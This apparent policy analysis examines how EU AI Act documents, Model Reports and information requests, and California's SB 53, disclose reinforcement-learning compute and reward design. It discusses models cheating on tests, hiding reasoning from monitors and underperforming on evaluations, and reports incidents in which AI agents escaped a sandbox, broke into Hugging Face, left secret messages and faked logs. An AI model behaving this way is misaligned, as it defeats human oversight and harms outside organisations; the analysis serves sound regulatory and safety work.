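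The form gives the most information about RL when a company modifies another provider's model heavily enough to become a provider itself. The company then documents only the modification, so if the modification consists only of RL, the total compute it reports is the compute used for RL. Few companies are likely to do this much training on someone else's model, and the largest RL runs are more likely to happen at companies that do their own pre-training.

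### Who can read the file

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, receives information from the completed form only on request. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and it can cover only the items strictly necessary for the office's work at that time. National authorities must request the information through the AI Office. Oliver and Bommasani expect them to do so mainly when checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model. The Omnibus made this somewhat rarer by putting the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose model comes from the same corporate group.

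| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process and rationale | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | One of four bands, from under one month to over six | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
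| Data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| How data was obtained | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Types and sources of data | Tick boxes | Tick boxes | Tick boxes |

The number of empty cells in the last column matters more than the coarser figures. A national authority that sees only "10^25" cannot distinguish a model just above the systemic-risk threshold from one several times larger, but it can still read the full description of the training process. A company that builds a product on the model can't read any of that description. It can learn from the tick boxes that the provider used private synthetic data, but a great many models use such data, and using it need not involve RL.

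Such a company can also request further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider must supply this, normally within 14 days, but may protect its trade secrets. A bank that wanted to use a model as an unsupervised agent could argue that it needs to know whether training rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, since this affects how far the bank can trust the agent's reports of its own work. The argument seems reasonable, but a provider would probably reply that its reward design is a trade secret.

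The public has no right to see the file. The AI Office and the national authorities must keep what they receive confidential, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the file.

Signatories must update the file when the facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and must keep old versions of the file until ten years after the model went on the market. If a developer adds RL after release, the compute total should rise in the next version of the file, and the increase would be the compute used for the additional training. An official would have to ask specifically for the earlier versions, though, because signatories answer a request with the information "in its most up-to-date form".

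### Notification at 10^25 FLOP

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or after the provider learns that it will. This notification is the only document about training compute that Articles 52 and 53 require a provider to send without being asked.

Before training starts, the provider will often know that its model will exceed the compute threshold, because the European Commission expects an advance estimate of cumulative compute. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before the developer runs any RL on it, and perhaps before the developer has decided what the RL will reward.

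In the notification, the Commission asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The officer in the worked example could send "1.1 × 10^25" with a paragraph of arithmetic. That paragraph might include a forecast for RL, but the notification would comply without one as long as the method was clear, and it would not need to describe the reward.

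Once a provider has notified the Commission that a model will cross the threshold, it does not have to notify again when it does more reinforcement learning after pre-training. The additional training does not create a new model or make the existing one cross the threshold again. The guidelines also do not require the provider to correct its compute estimate if the total turns out to be much higher.

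Suppose the developer in the worked example notifies the Commission of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and then continues RL for another year, until the total reaches 2.0 × 10^25. RL now accounts for 55% of training compute, up from 15%, and the notified figure is just over half the true total. The developer may also have sold several versions of the model under different names, each with more RL than the last. One notification covers them all if they descend from a single pre-training run. The developer must still update its technical file, but it doesn't have to show the update to anyone outside the company unless the AI Office requests it.

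This rule is practical because developers update their models constantly, and a new notification for each round of training would overwhelm the AI Office with paperwork about models it already supervises. The notification is meant to identify systemic-risk models, and one is enough for that, but it is a poor way to track how a model's training changes.

Later RL can trigger a notification if a model starts below the threshold and crosses it because of additional post-training. The provider could then hardly explain its calculation without mentioning post-training.

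The other situation arises when a provider argues that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to show what the model can or cannot do, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. It cannot rely on its safety measures. The Commission strongly advises including anything else that affects capabilities, such as training techniques, the number of training examples, expected tool use and expected context length. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the stricter class, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A large RL run that made the model much more capable would very likely be such a change.

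The result is a little perverse, because a provider that wants to show its model is weak has good reason to describe its training methods, while the developer of a leading model has little hope of making that argument and can send only the compute figure and the calculation behind it. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

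### The public summary of training content

The summary is the only one of these documents that everyone can read. A provider must publish it on its website by the day the model goes on the EU market, or by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. The summary must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). An incomplete summary can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

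The template covers data from every stage of training, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". It mentions reinforcement learning twice, both times in reference to where the data came from.

In the section on synthetic data, the provider ticks a box to indicate whether it, or someone acting for it, created AI-generated data to train the model. The section's introduction refers to training on the outputs of "another AI model" and gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. A provider that ticks yes specifies the type of data and names any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. For other models that generated the data, including its own unreleased ones, the provider gives some information, which may include a general description of their training data.

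The other mention is in the section for sources that fit nowhere else. That section covers data labelled by people the provider commissioned and "human generated data through reinforcement learning", which the provider describes in its own words. A company that hired thousands of experts to rate answers would have to mention them but not explain what they rated the answers for.

The template therefore covers RL with human feedback and RL with AI feedback, at least in outline. RL with automatic scoring is harder to classify. When a model attempts a programming task and a script runs the tests, neither a person nor "another" AI model has produced the data. A cautious provider would still tick the box for synthetic data, because the question itself covers any AI-generated data created for training, which includes the model's attempts. A provider that relied on the introduction could argue that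 the model's own attempts don't count. If the provider bought the programming tasks from a supplier, it would describe them in general terms as a private dataset. The provider would not need to explain in any of these answers how the tests produced a score.

The summary reveals even less about the amount. For text, the provider picks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The Commission wants the size of the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", but rollouts do not exist until training is under way. Providers may also leave out dynamic datasets, a category that probably covers a growing collection of rollouts. Even if the officer in the worked example added 2 trillion tokens of rollouts to 15 trillion tokens of pre-training text, the provider would still pick "over 10 trillion".

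The Commission chose to keep the summary general. The summary's main aim is to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer has used their material, and the AI Act's recitals say it should be comprehensive without being technically detailed. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". This compromise is sensible for copyright holders, who need to know which websites a developer copied but have little use for the details of a scoring script. It also means the public document deliberately leaves out reward design.

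A provider that trains a released model further must update the summary at six-month intervals if the new data changes the answers in it, or sooner if the change is materially significant. Another year of RL on the model's own attempts might not change any of the answers, and so might not require an update.

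## The EU's further duties for the largest models, and its power to ask for more

Besides keeping a technical file and publishing a summary of its training data, a provider whose model poses systemic risk has further duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could create across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties do not require the provider to describe how it trained the model, but it must also assess the sources of each risk, including risks that stem from developing the model. For example, if a model might deceive its developers or seek power, the behavior rewarded in training is a plausible source of that risk.

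### Alignment and fine-tuning in the technical file

Section 2 of Annex XI adds three items to the technical file of a systemic-risk model. The provider must describe its evaluations in detail. Where applicable, it must also describe the measures it took for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", and explain how the system's software components fit together.

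Developers use RL for much of their alignment work, so this phrase, read broadly, covers every RL run. The description must also be detailed, while the Model Documentation Form calls for only a general one. But the phrase comes right after the mention of red-teaming, so a provider could argue that it covers only safety work, not RL that teaches a model to fix software.

The EU's code of practice is close to the narrow reading. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in full in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise under Measure 10.1 to document the model's architecture, its integration into larger systems, their evaluations, and the safety mitigations they have implemented. According to the code's Transparency chapter, also hosted by the Future of Life Institute, this measure covers Section 2 of the annex. The measure no longer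 lists alignment and fine-tuning as a separate item. The code gives fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation, so a signatory could describe its refusal training in detail and omit its training on coding tasks, even if that used nearly all of its RL compute.

### What goes into a Model Report

Signatories must also send the AI Office a safety report, called a Model Report, on each systemic-risk model without waiting for a request. It is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market, and the company may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must justify the decision to go ahead and describe any major changes in the risk landscape.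 It doesn't have to describe training, so the AI Office might not receive that description until three weeks after release.

| Part of the report | What it could bring out about RL | A general answer that would probably comply |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, and differences from the company's earlier models | A large increase in RL, or a new kind of reward | "We used more RL than before, on a wider range of tasks." |
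| Specification of intended behaviour | What a judge looked for, if it marked rollouts against the specification | A link to the published specification |
| How the company uses the model | Whether the model scored rollouts for another model | "We use it in research and evaluation." |
| Safety mitigations and their limits | Whether training penalised suspicious reasoning | "Safety training may make some failures harder to detect." |
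| Development plans for the next six months | Plans for longer RL tasks | "We will continue to improve post-training." |
| Changes in the risk landscape | A new way of scaling RL, or less legible reasoning | "The model's reasoning is somewhat harder to read than before." |

The comparison with earlier models is the most useful part of the section on training method. If a company kept pre-training the same but used ten times as much RL, it could hardly explain how the new model differs without mentioning RL. But the description only has to be "high-level", so the company could leave out the factor of ten. The company also only has to compare the model with others it has put on the market, not with models it uses only internally.

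The **specification** sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise them, what it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message). It describes what the company wants from the model, which may differ from what the training rewarded. For example, a specification might prohibit the model from misreporting its own work, while most of the reward came from scripts that checked only whether its code passed the tests. A model that cheated on the tests would violate the specification and still get full marks. Some developers have a judge score answers against the specification, but signatories need not report how much of their training used such scoring.

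Companies must also describe the limits of their **safety mitigations**. The chapter's example is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. On a fair reading, a company that penalised suspicious reasoning during RL should disclose it here, since the penalty may have taught the model to hide its reasoning without changing its plans. Of the report's requirements, this is probably the closest to a direct question about reward.

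Under **changes in the risk landscape**, companies report developments that affect how they and others should manage risk. The examples include scaling laws that suggest "novel ways of improving model capabilities". The code defines a scaling law as a systematic relationship between performance and a variable such as training compute. A company's discovery that lengthening its RL tasks reliably improved performance on month-long projects would qualify. But by late 2026 a company could fairly argue that using more RL compute is no longer novel.

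Another example is when a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, becomes less legible to humans. The company has to report the change but not what caused it. One possible cause is reward design. Scoring only the result doesn't encourage the model to keep its reasoning readable, but if the score also covers the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever scores well.

The chapter requires much more detail about evaluations. Signatories must describe the tasks and how they scored them, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The chapter does not require the same details about RL runs, though they would answer most of safety researchers' questions.

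Model Reports track changes better than the one-off notification does. If further post-training changes a model enough to undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months, with a log of changes. A signatory that notified the Commission once and then continued RL for another year would have to send at least one updated report, and probably several. It could describe the extra training in a sentence, though, because the Model Report does not require a compute figure.

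Signatories also write a Framework, a document on how they manage risk across all their models, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Framework sets trigger points for quick safety tests during development, and a company may define these by training compute. If a company tests its models after every doubling of RL compute, its Framework would show that it tracks RL compute separately, whereas a monthly testing schedule would not show this.

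The public may see little of this information. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must cover the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations, but it need not describe the training method.

### Loss of control and where it comes from

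Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". When looking for the sources of a risk, companies consider the model's propensities, including power-seeking, collusion with other models, and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. They also consider whether it can plan over long horizons, evade oversight, or recognise that it is being tested. Researchers who study scheming worry about nearly the same traits.

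The list covers what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances of its use, but it does not mention training. The list is open-ended, so a company could add its reward design, but it does not have to.

Companies must also work out and report how each risk could materialise. For loss of control, they probably can't do this well without discussing what their RL rewarded, because the main argument about how models come to seek power is about training. But a company could still write that a model might acquire unintended goals, that its tests found no sign of them, and that it judges the risk acceptable. The tests must be designed to minimise the chance of the model deceiving the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. A model that is good at scheming might pass them anyway, so researchers also want evidence from training.

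Outside evaluators might learn more. Signatories normally have to use them, and must give them "relevant training data" as appropriate. For a study of power-seeking, that could include RL tasks and the rubrics used to score them. Signatories send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office with the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

Reward design could also come up after a serious incident, because signatories must analyse the incident's root cause, including the factors that contributed to the model's output. If an agent broke into another company's server to improve its score on a test, a proper analysis would cover whether training had rewarded similar shortcuts. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days but can leave out the root cause. The final report must include it and is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

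### Who has signed, and what the others must show

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about twenty other companies had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it committed to Model Reports but not to the Model Documentation Form. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers were not on the list.

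Article 55 applies to all of them if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market. As with the Transparency chapter, a non-signatory needs an adequate alternative way to comply, and the Act prescribes no format for it. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with the code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

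### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to request the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance (activeMind.legal, *Article 91*). The office can therefore ask for facts that no form covers. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

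The provider must answer by the Commission's deadline. Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information* notes that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't answer at all, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

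Under Article 92, the office can also evaluate a model itself, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets the rules on access. Access can include the model's weights (its parameters), source code, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

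It is unclear whether this access covers the scripts that scored the model's rollouts. The regulation gives access to "elements of the general-purpose AI model", and the scripts are not part of the finished model. However, some employees can read them.

Evaluators could also look for the effects of RL directly. If they had a commercial model's weights, they could run a test for reward-seeking like that of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues without knowing what the model's training had rewarded. To find out whether RL had caused any reward-seeking they found, they would also need checkpoints from earlier in training.

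*Article 93* allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission may make binding. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers, up to the same ceiling as for an incomplete training summary. All these powers took effect together, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

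### A request for RL share and reward sources

An official who wanted to know how much RL a model had received and what it rewarded could write something like this:

> We are assessing whether you have identified and reduced the risk of loss of control from your model, including the sources of that risk, as Article 55(1) requires. Under Article 91(1), please tell us:
>
> 1. How much compute you used for pre-training, for fine-tuning on examples, and for RL, with the RL figure divided into generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model.
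> 2. How long the RL tasks were, in tokens and in hours, for a typical task and for the longest 5%.
> 3. For each type of task that used more than 5% of RL compute, whether the score came from a test script, people, a reward model or a language-model judge, and whether it depended on the result, the steps or the written reasoning.
> 4. Whether you rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning at any stage, however briefly.
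> 5. The same facts for your previous leading model.

The developer in the worked example could answer the compute question in two lines and might need two pages for the other questions, none of which would require it to hand over code.

The official would have to show that this information is necessary to assess compliance. No court appears to have ruled on what "necessary" means in Article 91. The Commission has a similar power in competition cases, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. The request's opening sentence, which names the risk and the duty, is therefore as important as its questions.

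**Written reasoning** is the easiest topic to justify. Many developers monitor their models' reasoning for signs of bad intent, and some may rely on this monitoring when they argue that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can't judge that argument unless it knows whether training gave the model an incentive to disguise its reasoning.

The question about **reward sources** also has a good chance of passing the test. The Act requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risk, and the code lists misalignment and power-seeking among them. A company might object that its behavioural tests already show whether the model has these tendencies. The official could reply that test results alone may not be enough, because the code states that models may detect tests and underperform on purpose.

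**RL share** is harder to justify on its own. The provider has already notified the Commission that its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the office doesn't need the breakdown to classify the model. No one has established a percentage above which RL becomes dangerous, and *Training Natural Schemers* suggests that the amount matters much less than what the model was like beforehand. The figure is easier to justify alongside the reward sources, because it shows how much influence those rewards could have had. Task length has the same problem, although the disagreement between Shah and the researchers who worry more about scheming depends largely on it.

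The comparison with the previous model adds detail to something a signatory has already promised to describe. To request it from a non-signatory, the official would have to justify it as evidence of how the risk has changed.

The request would probably survive a challenge for a systemic-risk model. A demand for every task prompt and scoring script probably would not, at least as a first step, because a summary would serve the stated purpose. Article 55 does not apply to models below the systemic-risk threshold, so the office would have to rely on Annex XI's vaguer items about training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for.

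A company could not refuse to answer just because its reward design is a trade secret. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep any trade secrets they receive confidential, protect them against theft, and request only what is strictly necessary. The Commission's experts must accept the same rules. But because of Article 78, safety researchers outside the office would not see the answers. Even if the Commission fined the company, the company could identify business secrets in the decision before the Commission published it.

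### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a company has misdescribed its training can now report it.

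Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It did not send the safety requests to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

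By then, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

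The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Of the questions news outlets have described, this one comes closest to reward design, because a full answer might require explaining how training had affected the model's reasoning. No published account mentions a question about RL share or what training rewarded, but the office may have asked one, since the requests themselves do not appear to be public.

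The AI Office may also lack the staff to know what to ask. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following frontier AI developments. They called for a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers report, such as their compute use and evaluation results. According to Uuk's summary, the group argued that the strictest duties currently depend on providers' own declarations.

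In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during testing. Officials may argue that the incidents show a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

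If the exemption turns out to be broad, the office could have difficulty asking about the training of an unreleased model that a company uses only in its own research. It would have a stronger case for asking about a model already on the EU market, even though most of that model's RL came before release.

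## What California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and file

California's SB 53 gives state officials no equivalent of the EU AI Office's power to ask providers for facts that no form covers, so what they learn depends on what the law lists. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires four kinds of disclosure. Developers publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a transparency report. They also send summaries of risk from internal use of their models and reports of serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

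### How the law uses compute

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model that will take more than 10^26 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to large frontier developers.

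The law uses the compute figure only as a threshold. A company doesn't have to register, tell anyone that it has crossed the threshold, or show how it calculated the figure. For example, the model described earlier passes the threshold, at 1.02 × 10^26 operations, only if its developer counts the generation of rollouts. The developer could leave generation out, conclude that SB 53 doesn't apply, and file nothing. California officials would then have no figure to question, whereas the EU's notification rule at least gives regulators one.

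### The frontier AI framework

Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The EU's code also covers loss of control.

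The framework has ten required topics.

| The developer must describe how it approaches | Closest link to compute, training method or reward |
|---|---|
| Using official standards and industry best practice | Only if a standard covers training |
| Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them | The developer may choose to test after a set amount of compute |
| Applying mitigations | Safety training, if the developer relies on it |
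| Reviewing assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house | None |
| Using outside assessors | The developer may let them examine training |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report | The test for "changed" could be an amount of added RL |
| Securing unreleased weights | None |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The response could include tracing the cause to training |
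| Making sure staff carry out the framework | None |
| Managing risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Could cover what training rewarded |

Every link in the right-hand column is optional. A framework that never mentioned RL could still address all ten topics.

Developers must comply with whatever framework they publish, though, so they can bind themselves to more than the law requires. If a company promised to state the RL share of each new model, breaking that promise would be a violation. A lawyer reviewing the draft would presumably suggest removing the promise. If the company removed it after publication and the change was material, the company would have to post the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

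How detailed the frameworks should be is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 does not expressly authorize any agency to prescribe the level of detail, so officials may have to rely on persuasion or new legislation.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer has to include seven items:

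- its website address
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

These would fit on a postcard, and none of them concerns training.

Large developers must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for this model. An assessment of loss of control might well discuss RL, but a developer could also summarise the assessment and its result without mentioning training, for example by writing "we tested the model for deception and sabotage and judged the risk to be low". SB 53 does not require a high-level account of how the company trained the model and how that training differed from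 that of its earlier models, as the EU Model Report does.

Developers may put all this in a system card, the longer document that many of them already publish with a new model. The law encourages but doesn't require them to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, so a company that includes a section on RL in its system card does so by choice.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can use a model in-house for months, perhaps to score another model's rollouts during RL, before any report is due. Further RL after deployment may not require a new report. Suppose the developer of the 1.02 × 10^26 model doubles its RL over the following year, adding 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and releases the results as a series of updates. Whether an update is a "substantially modified version" depends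 largely on the criteria in the developer's own framework. If those criteria refer only to scores on dangerous-capability tests, the extra RL requires no new report until those scores change.

### The internal-use summary

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their frontier models in-house. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. Because the summary is due even without a release or an accident, it is the only route by which the state might learn about training while a model is still private.

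A frank summary could tell the office something about reward design that no public document has to contain. For example, if a company uses an agent to write most of its research code, its assessment ought to consider whether the agent might sabotage that code. The company might then explain that training rewarded the agent for passing tests, that the agent sometimes cheats on them, and that staff check its work for this reason.

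The law doesn't require any of it. It prescribes no headings for the summary, and the phrase "any assessment" suggests that a developer with no new assessment has nothing to summarise. RL itself probably doesn't count as internal use either. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which implies that training is development and not use. On that reading, the summary would cover a finished agent working on the company's code but not the same agent attempting practice tasks during RL, even with the same tools.

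Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly filing could become a formality, with companies sending much the same text each time and burying anything important. The office would struggle to prevent this because SB 53 doesn't let it demand the full assessment or ask follow-up questions.

The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request state documents. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not include the summaries.

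### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
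- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The last is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and it comes close to a legal definition of scheming. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

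A model might learn during RL to cheat on coding tests and to write innocent-looking reasoning so that the monitor doesn't notice. This is deception that defeats the developer's monitoring, and it happens in an ordinary training run rather than in an evaluation designed to elicit it. But the developer could reasonably say that cheating on practice problems doesn't make a billion-dollar disaster more likely. The risk condition will therefore usually keep such behaviour out of the reports while it is still harmless, which is when researchers who worry about scheming would most like to hear about it.

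The condition had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deception aimed at monitoring. If the incident still did not meet the threshold, the most likely reason is the risk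 condition, which is hard to apply to an attack that injured nobody but showed what the models could do.

OpenAI did disclose the events to the EU's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out.

Even an incident report would reveal little about training. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could write: "On 3 March an agent working on internal research disabled our monitoring of its actions and concealed that it had done so." Signatories to the EU code would also have to analyse the root cause. In California the developer may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. This gap is notable because some politicians already look to training for the cause. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that RL was "the exact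 issue that caused" the OpenAI incident.

From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

### Employees, and the rule against false statements

SB 53 protects some employees who tell the authorities what a model's training rewarded. A frontier developer may not stop a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

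SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to "covered" employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers but probably not the engineer who writes scoring scripts for coding tasks, who may know more about the reward than anyone. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow definition to late amendments, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the same amendments removed protection for contractors. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations.

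Staying silent about reward design doesn't violate SB 53, but lying about it could. The law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a system card states that the company never penalised the model's written reasoning, and uses this to argue that monitoring the reasoning will catch dangerous plans. If an engineer knows that one RL run did penalise it, the statement is false on a point that matters for safety, and the engineer has a violation to report.

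SB 53's most useful effect on training disclosures is probably the legal risk it creates for companies that describe their RL inaccurately. Companies don't have to describe their RL at all, but this risk gives readers somewhat more reason to believe what they volunteer. It also gives cautious companies another reason to volunteer less.

### Redactions, penalties and enforcement

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction rules hardly matter for RL, because developers don't have to include their reward designs in these documents.

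A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to the Assembly committee. For a company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model faces no civil penalty under the act for ignoring its duties.

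Officials also have no routine way to find violations. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

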